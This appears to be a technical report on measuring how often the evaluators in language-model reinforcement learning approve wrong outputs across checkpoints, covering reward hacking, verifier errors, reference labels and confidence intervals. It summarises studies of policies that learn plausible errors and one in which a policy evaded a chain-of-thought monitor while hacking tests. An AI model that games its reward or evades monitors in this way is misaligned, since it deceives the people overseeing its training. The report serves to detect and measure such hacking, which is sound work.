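# Tracking evaluator false-positive rates across reinforcement learning checkpoints

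## What an evaluator's false-positive rate is, and why training can raise it

An evaluator's false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it approves. In reinforcement learning, a language model earns reward whenever an evaluator approves its output. Each false positive therefore rewards a mistake, and training makes rewarded behaviour more common. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that almost all the error rates they collected come from fixed sets of outputs, whereas a model's outputs keep changing during training.

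### The parts of a training run

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes outputs in response to prompts. An evaluator judges each output, and the judgment becomes a number called the reward. Training then updates the policy to make high-reward outputs more likely. Engineers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during training.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare outputs and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and its scores serve as the reward. Human mistakes therefore get into the reward. If raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model will probably do the same.

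Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a programmatic check, which compares the final answer to a maths problem with an answer key or runs generated code against a set of tests. The name comes from the Tülu 3 training recipe, and DeepSeek-R1 made the approach popular. The reward is usually 1 or 0. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several outputs for the same prompt, scores them all, and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The calculation is the same whether or not the verifier was right to accept an output. As Gupta and Joshi put it, GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. Reward hacking is when a policy gains reward by exploiting errors in the evaluator or the task instead of doing the task.

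An evaluator is anything that approves or rejects outputs, including people, answer checkers, test suites, language models acting as judges, and monitors. A monitor reads what a policy did, often including its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer or action), and flags signs of hacking. The training evaluator is the one whose verdicts produce the reward. A held-out evaluator is used only for measurement and affects neither the reward nor the choice of checkpoint.

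### Verdict against truth

Measuring an evaluator requires a second, better verdict on the same outputs, called the reference label, which must come from a source independent of the evaluator. Each output then falls into one of four cells, depending on the evaluator's verdict and the reference label. The counts here are for an invented batch of 1,000 outputs, half of them correct.

| | Output is correct | Output is wrong or hacked |
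|---|---|---|
| Evaluator approves | 450 (true positives) | 150 (false positives) |
| Evaluator rejects | 50 (false negatives) | 350 (true negatives) |

The evaluator approved 150 of the 500 wrong outputs (right-hand column), so its false-positive rate (FPR) is 30%. Of the 600 outputs it approved (top row), 150 are wrong, so the wrong share of approvals is 25%. The literature uses the name "false positive rate" for both.

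An evaluator can do well on one column of the table and badly on the other. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and approved no wrong ones. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and approved 33.6% of the wrong ones. Youden's J combines the two columns by subtracting the approval rate on wrong outputs from the approval rate on correct ones, so a perfect evaluator has a J of 1 and a useless one has 0. The rule-based checker has a J of about 0.90, the language-model verifier about 0.50, and the invented evaluator in the table 0.60.

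In work on monitoring, a "positive" is an output flagged as misbehaviour, so a "false positive" is a flag on an innocent output. A judge's approval of a wrong answer corresponds instead to a monitor's failure to flag a hack. Researchers report this error through recall, the share of hacked outputs that the monitor flags.

The mismatch can badly mislead readers. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to pass the programming tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its chain of thought. The policy they selected hacked on 86.3% of its attempts. Their monitor flagged 1.4% of the hacks and 2.9% of everything else, and their results table lists the 2.9% under "FPR". A reader used to judges would think the monitor was excellent, although it missed 98.6% of the hacks. For consistency, this report counts a missed hack as an approval, so a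 monitor's FPR is 1 minus its recall (98.6% in this case). A flag on an acceptable output is called a false alarm.

What counts as a false positive also depends on what a monitoring paper uses as ground truth. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports one score for whether the monitor can recognise that a policy was trained on a faulty reward, so flagging a harmless output from such a policy counts as a success.

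### Why the approval rate is a poor guide

A training run logs the approval rate as a matter of course, because with a reward of 1 or 0 it is simply the average reward. Accuracy is harder to come by. Every approval falls on either a correct output or a wrong one, so the two are linked by an identity:

approval rate = accuracy × approval rate on correct outputs + (1 − accuracy) × FPR

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) starts from the same equation to show that the raw share of outputs a judge approves is a biased estimate of accuracy. For example, if a policy has an accuracy of 0.5 and an evaluator approves 90% of its correct outputs, an FPR of 0.3 gives an approval rate of 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, and 25% of approvals are wrong. If the FPR rises to 0.6 while accuracy stays at 0.5, the approval rate rises to 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75, and 40% of approvals are wrong.

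A real improvement in accuracy can produce the same curve. If the FPR stays at 0.3 and accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the approval rate is again 0.75.

| Checkpoint (invented) | Accuracy | FPR | Approval rate | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 25% |
| Later, only the FPR rose | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 40% |
| Later, only accuracy rose | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 10% |
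| Later, both rose | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 14% |

The reward alone doesn't distinguish the two middle rows below the start. Separating them requires reference labels or a correction that uses known error rates. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) could log average reward alongside true accuracy because they chose arithmetic problems, which, unlike most tasks, have an exact checker.

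The wrong share of approvals can fall even as the FPR rises. In the last row, the FPR has doubled since the start of training, but the wrong share of approvals has fallen from 25% to 14% because the policy now makes so few mistakes. Two studies of the same released programs show this happening with real models. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and HumanEval+ is the same set with about 80 times as many tests. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original tests as the evaluator and the extended ones as the reference. They found that stronger models produce fewer "false positives", meaning the share of passing programs that are wrong. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) used their samples to compute the share of wrong programs that pass, task by task. That share rises with model strength, from 1.5% for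 Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o.

Iyengar presents the rise as a replication of the earlier result, although one quantity is the share of wrong programs that are approved and the other is the share of approved programs that are wrong. Both findings can hold, because a strong model writes few wrong programs and a larger share of those few pass the tests. Anyone comparing checkpoints needs to know which fraction is reported. The wrong share of approvals indicates how far to trust an approved output. The FPR is the better measure of the evaluator, since it does not change merely because the policy got more answers right.

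The identity can be rearranged as approval rate = FPR + J × accuracy, which also shows how a rising FPR affects learning. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the FPR term and leaves a difference between right and wrong outputs that is proportional to J, as Gupta and Joshi explain. This holds when the evaluator's errors depend only on whether an output is correct, and GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation adds a further factor. In the worked example, J falls from 0.6 to 0.3, which halves the reward advantage of a correct output over a wrong one.

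### How the rate of a fixed evaluator can move

An evaluator's FPR can rise during training even if the evaluator doesn't change. Suppose it approves 10% of obvious errors and 80% of plausible ones. Early in training, 80% of the policy's wrong outputs are obvious and 20% are plausible, so the FPR is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 80% = 24%. Later, 30% are obvious and 70% are plausible, so the same evaluator's FPR is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 80% = 59%.

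Training pushes the mix of errors toward plausible ones because they receive more reward than obvious ones. Under this evaluator, an obvious error receives 0.1 on average, a plausible error 0.8, and a correct output 0.9 if the earlier figure still holds. Turning an obvious error into a plausible one therefore raises expected reward by 0.7, while turning a plausible error into a correct output raises it by only 0.1 and may be much harder. This shift can happen without the policy intending to deceive anyone.

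Training can also raise the FPR by making a model more competent, which changes the mix of wrong answers even if the model isn't exploiting the evaluator. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and then judge each other's solutions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, correctly rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, so its FPR rose from 32% to 83%. The comparison used only problems that every model had answered incorrectly at least once, so the difference isn't just due to strong models failing on a separate set of hard questions. When another model checked for surface-level errors such as self-contradiction, it found fewer of them the stronger the solver was. Strong models tended to make an early mistake and then reason coherently from it.

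This is good evidence that the obvious/plausible mixture is real, but weaker evidence about training. Zhou and colleagues compared models from different families, and none of them was being trained on reward from the judge in question. Checkpoints of one policy may differ much less.

Some evaluators score outputs and approve those above a threshold, which makes their false-positive rate harder to interpret than that of a pass/fail test, which has no threshold to reset. Iyengar compared two Llama-3.1 models and found that, at a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models approved more wrong answers from the 70-billion-parameter version than from the 8-billion one. Resetting the threshold for each model so that 90% of its correct answers passed reduced the count to 9 of 19, about what chance would give. The larger model's right and wrong answers had both scored higher. A rise in a scored evaluator's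 false-positive rate may therefore reflect calibration, and interpreting it also requires the approval rate on correct outputs.

### Random and systematic errors

Whether training can change the FPR depends on whether the evaluator's errors are random. Egashira and colleagues define random noise as error that is independent of the question and the output, given whether the output is correct. The usual model is an evaluator that flips its verdict with a fixed probability. Its FPR stays constant throughout training because no feature of a wrong output makes approval more likely. An evaluator that approved 24% of wrong outputs at random, whether obviously wrong or plausible, would still have an FPR of 24% after the shift in the example.

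The question and the output determine whether a systematic error occurs. For example, a checker might approve any answer close to the true one, or any output that contains a certain keyword. The policy can learn to produce or avoid the features that trigger these errors, so the FPR can change during training. When Egashira and colleagues made their arithmetic checker approve any answer close to the true one, the FPR rose to nearly 1 by about step 50.

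A policy can't necessarily use a systematic error. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive "exploitable" only if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A wrong entry in an answer key is systematic because it affects the same question every time, but the policy can't learn a general trick from it. Training can also lower the false-positive rate, for instance by turning plausible errors into correct answers while leaving the crude ones.

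An FPR therefore describes an evaluator paired with a particular source of outputs. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) defines the rate over the generator's own wrong outputs, because a verifier can be excellent on random errors and still miss the errors its own generator tends to make. Fiedler reports that, on biology questions, a judge built on Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. On maths questions, its J was nearly the same for both models (0.64 and 0.67), so calibration sometimes carries over. Nobody could have known which case applied without labels for both models.

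Successive checkpoints pose the same problem, and a rate measured once, before training, does not describe the later ones. For evaluators that compare an output with a reference answer, Gupta and Joshi still call this drift a hypothesis, supported mainly by Zhou and colleagues' work on judges without a reference. They recommend reporting the FPR on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. This is a minimum, because two measurements can't show when the rate changed. In the planted-error run above, nearly all of the rise came in the first 50 of 500 steps.

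## Choosing the reference labels and the outputs to test

Anyone who measures a false-positive rate must first decide which outputs are wrong. That decision has to rest on labels the evaluator cannot see. If a judge's prompt contains the answer key, an error in the key misleads the judge and the reference alike. If the labels feed into the reward, the policy can learn to satisfy them too. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, kept an answer check out of every prompt and every reward and used it only for auditing. (This is a different Zhou from the lead author of *Variation in Verification*.)

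### Five sources of labels

The reference labels that take the least work come from comparing the policy's final answer with a known one. Once the answer key exists, each further label takes almost no work, so a team can label outputs from every checkpoint. The method needs questions with one short answer, and most of its errors are rejections of correct answers written in an unexpected form. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a rule-based checker that rejected 0.028672 because the key had the equivalent fraction, 448/15625. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of maths checkers, found one that accepts an expression but rejects the same expression followed by a full stop.

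In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. The ratio of false rejections varies by problem source. *TinyV* (2025) puts it above 50% for the worst source and attributes most false rejections to language differences, especially where an answer contains words. Questions with whole-number answers avoid most of these errors. Loose tolerances cause false acceptances instead. One checker in the audit allows a deviation of one part in 10,000, so it rejected every off-by-one answer below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upward.

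An exact-match reference shares few errors with a judge that reads the reasoning without an answer key, but it may share many with a training evaluator that also checks answers. If both use the same faulty key, both reject the right answer and approve the wrong one, so comparing them won't reveal the errors.

For code, the usual reference is a larger set of tests than the one behind the reward. Running tests takes little compute, but writing them takes skilled people's time. APPS, a set of algorithmic programming problems, has about 34 tests per problem, which people wrote without a time limit. Some wrong programs will still pass. If the reward uses a subset of the same tests, the evaluator also approves every wrong program that the reference misses, because a program that passes all the tests passes the subset. Suppose 200 programs are wrong, 40 of them pass the training tests, and 10 of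 those 40 pass the full suite. The true FPR is 20%. The reference finds only 190 of the wrong programs, and the evaluator approves 30 of those, so the measured FPR is 15.8%.

Extra tests can also reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests for MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, passed 15.3% of the samples that an extended suite rejected, but on inspection only about half of those samples were wrong. Tests written by language models can be much worse. In a code-repair study covered by the same survey, 61.9% of the model-written tests were defective and rejected even the known-good patch.

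These false rejections tend to cluster by task. In *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests checkers that models write for agent tasks, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from checkers that rejected everything on their task. A team can find most such cases by running a known-good solution through each task's tests, then drop the tasks where it fails.

Experts without a time limit can label outputs that can't be checked against a short answer or with tests. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, consider such labels too expensive for large-scale training or evaluation. They paid their time-limited evaluators up to $3 for a three-minute reading question and up to $9 for a ten-minute check of a program, and experts without a time limit presumably cost more.

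Experts may also fall for the same fluent arguments as the human evaluators they are supposed to check. Wen and colleagues avoided this on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answer to each question before the policy wrote anything, so its arguments could not influence the labels. Labelling questions instead of outputs also reduces the experts' work, because each label can be reused for every checkpoint.

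Open-ended answers rarely allow this, so a panel of stronger models is a common substitute. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of criteria (a rubric). Their reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each criterion needs a verdict from all three models at every checkpoint, which they call expensive. They counted a credited criterion as an error only if all three models rejected it. This rule makes false rejections by the reference rarer, but it also counts the credit as correct whenever the three models disagree.

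Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the panel with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They used macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to how well a grader identifies passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger of the two training evaluators, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. On this evidence, the panel is hardly more accurate than the evaluator it is used to check, so its value as a reference depends on whether its mistakes differ from the evaluator's.

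Models from different families still share some mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine frontier judges are equivalent to about two independent votes. In Zhou's experiments with three smaller judges (4 to 12 billion parameters), all three accepted the same 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors were independent. A panel of those judges would have labelled all 581 answers correct and left them out of the false-positive count.

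The overlap in judges' errors can also change during training. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 44% to 55% as Zhou's policy trained. A reference panel that made the same errors would miss more of the false positives at each later checkpoint, so the measured rise would be smaller than the real one. Zhou found that a judge resists wrong answers much better if it has to write down its own answer before using the policy's. A reference panel can do the same wherever questions have definite answers.

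Outputs with planted errors don't need separate labelling, because whoever plants the errors already knows the outputs are wrong. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generated wrong completions by applying known changes, such as a wrong argument in a tool call, and ran the study on a local machine without a GPU. A deliberately faulty maths checker approved 83% of the wrong completions. The rate might differ for a policy's own mistakes, which might be easier or harder to catch than Ray's planted errors.

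Egashira and colleagues planted the fault in the checker and kept the policy's own outputs, so they knew the true FPR throughout training, though only for an artificial fault. Their results are also a reason not to rank evaluators by one early measurement. When they halved the range of wrong answers that the checker approved and put it all on one side of the true answer, the initial FPR was lower than with the symmetric range, but the training outcome was worse.

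Planted errors also make a good control. A team can mix the same 50 into the batch from every checkpoint. If the evaluator starts approving more of them, the cause is a change in the evaluator rather than the policy. Raters may be tired, or a provider may have updated the judge model.

### How reference errors fake a trend

Small errors in the reference labels can make the measured FPR rise steeply even when the true FPR is constant. For example, a reference might wrongly reject 5% of the correct outputs in a set of 1,000. If the evaluator approves 95% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones at every checkpoint, its true FPR stays at 20%.

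| Accuracy (invented) | Truly wrong outputs | Correct outputs the reference rejects | Approved by the evaluator, out of both groups | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 124 of 525 | 24% |
| 80% | 200 | 40 | 78 of 240 | 32.5% |
| 90% | 100 | 45 | 63 of 145 | 43% |

At 80% accuracy, the evaluator approves 40 of the 200 wrong outputs and 38 of the 40 correct ones that the reference rejected. At 90% accuracy, only 100 outputs are wrong, but the reference now rejects 45 correct ones. The measured FPR is a weighted average of the true FPR (20%) and the approval rate on correct outputs that the reference rejected (95%), and the 95% rate gets more weight as wrong outputs become scarcer. The measured FPR therefore rises when training succeeds, just as it would if the policy were learning to fool its evaluator.

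The example assumes that the evaluator's errors are independent of the reference's. Suppose instead that both fail on the same notation, so the evaluator rejects the same correct outputs as the reference. The measured FPR is then 40 out of 240 (16.7%) at 80% accuracy and 20 out of 145 (13.8%) at 90%. The true rate is still 20%, but the evaluator now seems to improve.

Wrong approvals by the reference do less harm if they are random. If the reference accepts 5% of 200 wrong outputs at random, 190 remain labeled wrong. The evaluator approves 38 of those, so the measured false-positive rate is still 20%. Wrong approvals bias the rate downward when the evaluator tends to approve the same outputs, as with the nested test suites. For a policy with high accuracy, the reference's false rejections are therefore worth checking first.

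Checking the disagreements by hand corrects most of the error. At 90% accuracy, the evaluator approves and the reference rejects only 63 of the 1,000 outputs. A careful reader who doesn't know which of the two approved would find about 43 of them correct. Removing those from both the numerator and the denominator leaves 20 out of 102, or 19.6%. This doesn't catch wrong outputs that both approve, so a small random sample of joint approvals needs checking too.

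A stricter reference isn't necessarily better. Ray treats the strict checkers in the study as proxies for the truth. The open-source checker math-verify approved 10 of 60 completions that Ray's rules counted as wrong. All 10 contained the right value but not in the required final-answer form, so whether they are false positives depends on what the task asked for. A stricter checker approved none of the 10, but it could read only 76 of the 100 completions in the full set, while math-verify could read 90.

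### Choosing checkpoints and prompts

The right spacing between checkpoints depends on how fast the evaluator fails, which nobody knows in advance. Fifty steps were enough in the planted-error run. In runs that Gupta and Joshi survey, policies settled on empty outputs within about 170 steps, a logic checker's reward drifted from true performance at about step 250, and a fine-tuned judge's reward did the same near step 450.

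Storage costs less than labels, so a team can save checkpoints often, label outputs from the first, the last and a few in between, and then label more wherever the false-positive rate changed. Mahmoud and colleagues were able to evaluate every 25 iterations because models did the labelling. The series should include the policy before any training as the baseline. The team should choose checkpoints by step number, because a checkpoint picked for its high reward is more likely to be one where the evaluator approved many wrong outputs.

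Training prompts show which mistakes were rewarded during training, and held-out prompts show how accurate the evaluator is on new questions. If a test suite misses a bug on one task, the policy is rewarded for that bug whenever the task recurs and may learn it for that task only. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) locates such gaps task by task before training begins. A rise in the FPR on training prompts alone is probably caused by a gap of this kind, whereas a rise on both sets suggests that the policy has learned something general. Zhou audits on held-out questions, as do Mahmoud and colleagues. Whichever set a team chooses, it should use the same prompts for every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues use a fixed 300 in each field.

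Training already produces many judged outputs, called rollouts, and reusing them avoids generating more. They include the errors that actually earned reward. They are less suitable for comparing checkpoints, because each batch contains different prompts and comes from a slightly different policy. The log may also be incomplete. Gupta and Joshi describe DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops every group of outputs with identical rewards. If the log keeps only the groups used for updates, it omits every question on which the evaluator approved all the outputs, including any where a hack succeeded every time. Sampling new outputs from each checkpoint avoids these problems.

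Fresh samples from each checkpoint need the same instructions, temperature (which controls how random the sampling is) and length limit. The instructions can matter a lot. In Zhou's results, a Qwen3 policy with 4 billion parameters ended training with an FPR of 0.91 when it had to answer in a terse format without reasoning, and 0.54 when it could reason first. The second figure comes from a single run on a different question set, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

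Even an unchanged length limit can distort the FPR. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs with the weaker evaluator, responses grew to 4.1 times their original length. A limit that rarely matters at the start may therefore cut off many outputs later, and an output without a final answer counts as wrong under exact match. The evaluator will probably reject most of these outputs, which lowers the FPR for a reason unrelated to its judgment. A generous limit and a count of truncated outputs at each checkpoint address this problem.

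Evaluators should not know which checkpoint an output comes from. Wen and colleagues withheld this from their evaluators, who might otherwise have expected the trained version to be better. For a model judge, removing step numbers and file names from the prompt and pinning the judge's version is enough. Human evaluators should also judge outputs from all checkpoints in mixed order and within one period of work. If they judge early checkpoints in March and late ones in May, any change in how they judge looks like a change in the policy.

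People also remember questions, and someone who has worked through one will judge the next answer to it better, so Wen and colleagues never showed an evaluator the same question twice. Following this rule takes a lot of work when there are many checkpoints, because each question needs as many people as there are checkpoints. With 250 questions and 10 checkpoints, 10 people can each judge all 250 questions once, taking 25 from each checkpoint, so that a lenient evaluator affects all checkpoints equally. At three minutes per verdict, that takes 125 hours. Wen and colleagues' whole study, which mostly compared policies before and after training, took 150 hours. A model judge that starts afresh on each call can judge the same question any number of times, because it doesn't remember earlier answers.

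### Choosing the denominator

Published error rates sometimes use the wrong denominator. The MATH-500 figures in Gupta and Joshi's survey gave the language-model verifier a J of about 0.50, but their original source, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, reports 168 wrong approvals and 81 wrong rejections as shares of all 500 items. The 81 wrongly rejected answers were correct, so at most 419 answers were wrong, and the FPR is at least 168/419, or 40%. However many of the 500 answers were correct, J cannot exceed 0.04, so the verifier was close to useless on these outputs. The rule-based checker's J of 0.90 is also an upper limit, since its 52 wrong rejections are likewise a share of all 500.

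An error rate can also look good when its denominator is zero or when the evaluator never assesses the outputs. In Ray's tests, an open-source validator approved none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it could not parse any of them. Ray reports the share of outputs that each checker could read alongside the error rates, and writes "N/A" when a rate's denominator is zero.

Even a correct denominator changes during training, because the policy stops getting some questions wrong. This can change the overall false-positive rate even if the evaluator approves 20% of wrong answers to easy questions and 50% of wrong answers to hard ones at every checkpoint.

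| Checkpoint (invented) | Wrong on easy questions | Wrong on hard questions | Wrong answers approved | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 200 | 300 | 40 + 150 = 190 of 500 | 38% |
| Later | 50 | 250 | 10 + 125 = 135 of 300 | 45% |

The rate rises by 7 points although the evaluator is exactly as good as before on each kind of question. This composition effect differs from a shift toward plausible errors, in which wrong answers to the same question become harder to catch. The 45% is correct for the later checkpoint, and someone deciding whether to rely on the evaluator needs it, but it isn't evidence that the policy has become more persuasive.

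Difficulty may matter less in practice than in this example. Zhou and colleagues sorted questions into four groups by difficulty and found no consistent relation between difficulty and how often judges rejected wrong answers. Difficulty did affect how often judges approved correct answers, so J can shift with the mix of questions even where the FPR doesn't. Changes in the mix of other features, such as topic or answer format, could still shift the FPR.

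Mahmoud and colleagues encountered a related problem. When they pooled all prompts and checkpoints, responses that satisfied more of the rubric seemed to contain as many false claims or fewer, because hard prompts had both low rubric scores and many errors. To isolate the changes within each prompt, they subtracted its average across checkpoints. They then found that responses to the same prompt contained more false claims when they satisfied more of the rubric.

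One remedy is to count only the questions that both checkpoints get wrong, as Wen and colleagues did with human evaluators. If the later checkpoint's 300 errors are all on questions that the early one also got wrong, the evaluator approves 45% at both and the apparent rise disappears. This method discards the 200 other questions that the early checkpoint got wrong, and would also discard any that only the later one got wrong. The remaining questions tend to be harder, so the result doesn't describe the policy's errors as a whole. The set also shrinks with each added checkpoint, because every checkpoint must get a question wrong for it to count. Comparing each checkpoint only with the starting policy keeps more questions, but each comparison covers a different set.

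Reweighting keeps all the wrong outputs. A team computes the FPR separately for easy and hard questions, then combines the two rates with the same weights at every checkpoint. With the early mix of 40% easy and 60% hard, the later checkpoint's rate is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 50% = 38%, the same as at the start. The reweighted rate no longer reflects the mix of errors that a user would meet. It also relies heavily on small groups, since the later checkpoint's 50 easy errors carry 40% of the weight.

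The difficulty labels must come from outside the run, because a question that was hard for the policy at the start may be easy for it later. Zhou and colleagues use the average success rate of 15 models with 64 attempts each. Reweighting corrects only for differences between the groups you define. If the policy stops making arithmetic slips on hard questions but continues to make conceptual errors, a rise in the false-positive rate within the "hard" group may only reflect the changed mix of errors.

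At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues take only the criteria that the training evaluator credits now but did not credit 25 iterations earlier, and compute the rubric-weighted share that the panel unanimously rejects. This focuses on what training has just changed and excludes errors that the policy started with, but it also excludes every false positive that persists from one checkpoint to the next. Because it leaves out wrong outputs that the evaluator rejects, it measures the share of new approvals that are wrong, not an FPR.

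That share can rise even when the evaluator has become no easier to fool. Suppose each interval between checkpoints adds 30 wrong approvals by chance. Early in training, the policy also gains 70 correct approvals, so 30% of new approvals are wrong. Later, it has little left to learn and gains only 10 correct approvals, so 75% are wrong. The share also depends on the length of the interval, because a longer gap between checkpoints leaves out errors that appear and disappear within it. Anyone who uses this measure should therefore publish the number of new correct approvals with the percentage and keep the spacing constant throughout the run.

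## Estimating the rate at each checkpoint and comparing checkpoints

A team with reference labels for a checkpoint's outputs can calculate the false-positive rate directly. Judging the estimate's precision is harder, because only wrong outputs count toward the sample size and a good policy produces few of them.

### The estimate and its interval

If an evaluator approves 30 of 100 wrong outputs, the estimated FPR is 30%. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true rate by chance:

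standard error = √(FPR × (1 − FPR) ÷ number of wrong outputs)

For a false-positive rate of 30% measured on 100 wrong outputs, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100), or 4.6 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 21% to 39%. The 100 in the formula is the number of wrong outputs, even if the team had to label 500 outputs to find them. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) makes the same point about recall, where the sample size is the number of texts that people classified as positive, not the total number of texts.

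This interval is unreliable for small counts. If the evaluator approves none of 20 wrong outputs, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as though 20 outputs had proved the evaluator perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations whose true rates they knew. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which for n wrong outputs and z = 1.96 is:

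[FPR + z²/2n ± z√(FPR(1 − FPR)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The 95% Wilson interval is 0% to 16% for 0 approvals out of 20, and 22% to 40% for 30 out of 100. A Bayesian interval with a uniform prior performs about as well in simulations. The Clopper–Pearson, or exact, interval is safe but wider than necessary.

Comparing two checkpoints takes many more wrong outputs than describing one. Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. Each checkpoint then needs about

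(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 353 wrong outputs,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. If the policy is 80% accurate, only one output in five is wrong, so the team has to label about 1,765 outputs per checkpoint. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language-model evaluations, automates this kind of calculation.

| Rates to tell apart | Wrong outputs needed per checkpoint | Labels at 50% accuracy | Labels at 80% accuracy | Labels at 90% accuracy |
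|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | 90 | 180 | 450 | 900 |
| 30% and 40% | 353 | 706 | 1,765 | 3,530 |
| 30% and 35% | 1,374 | 2,748 | 6,870 | 13,740 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. If training has worked, the later checkpoints, where a rise in the FPR is most worrying, also require the most labels.

### Labelling approvals and rejections separately

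A team can usually get the evaluator's verdicts without extra work and use them to decide which outputs to label. Suppose the evaluator approves 600 of 1,000 outputs and rejects 400. The team labels a random 200 from each group and finds 50 wrong outputs among the labeled approvals and 175 among the labeled rejections.

| | Outputs | Labelled | Wrong among labelled | Estimated wrong in the whole group |
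|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 200 | 50 (25%) | 150 |
| Rejected | 400 | 200 | 175 (87.5%) | 350 |

The estimated FPR is 150 ÷ (150 + 350) = 30%. The scaling counts each labelled approval as three outputs and each labelled rejection as two. Without it, the estimate would be 50 out of 225, or 22%, which is too low because the team labelled half of the rejections but only a third of the approvals. *Efficient Estimation and Evaluation of Prediction Rules in Semi-Supervised Settings* (2020) found in simulations that this weighting was crucial for valid accuracy estimates.

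Estimating the FPR requires labeling rejections as well as approvals. All the false positives are among the approvals, but the FPR also depends on how many wrong outputs the evaluator rejected. Labeling only the approvals gives the share that are wrong, which is 25% here. Those 150 wrong approvals give an FPR of 30% (150 out of 500) if 350 of the 400 rejections are wrong, but 60% (150 out of 250) if only 100 are.

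The number of labels this design saves depends on how the team splits them between approvals and rejections. In the example, 400 labels split evenly are about as precise as 480 labels on randomly chosen outputs. Splitting them into roughly 330 approvals and 70 rejections would match about 620 random labels. Approvals need more labels because there are more of them, their correctness is less predictable, and an error in the count of wrong approvals changes the FPR more than an error of the same size among the rejections.

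*AB/BA analysis* (2022), a paper on comparing speech-recognition models that detect a keyword, uses a standard rule called Neyman allocation. Each group gets labels in proportion to its size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the expected rate in that group. For an FPR, which is a ratio of two estimated counts, each group's share must also reflect how strongly its count affects the ratio. An early sample of perhaps 50 labels can supply rough values.

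The saving is larger when the outputs of interest are rare, as hacks often are early in training. If 1% of outputs were hacked, a random sample of 400 would contain about four hacks, too few to estimate a monitor's recall. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) faced this problem with a model that finds paragraphs about wages in notes of interviews with firms. Its developers sorted paragraphs into ten groups by the model's score and sampled 60 from each. In 1,000 simulated draws, the spread of the recall estimates was 0.014 with this method, compared with 0.034 with random sampling.

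A monitor's suspicion score could define the groups in the same way, and it doesn't have to be accurate. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that a poor classifier makes stratified sampling less efficient but doesn't bias it, since people still assign every label. However, the team must label some outputs from every group, including the one with the lowest scores. Missed hacks are most likely to be in that group, and each one found there counts for many outputs, so finding even one can shift the estimate a lot.

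### Comparing checkpoints on the same prompts

If every checkpoint answers the same prompts, part of the sampling noise cancels when you compare them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference between two models question by question. In his worked example, where the two models' scores correlate at 0.5, this reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

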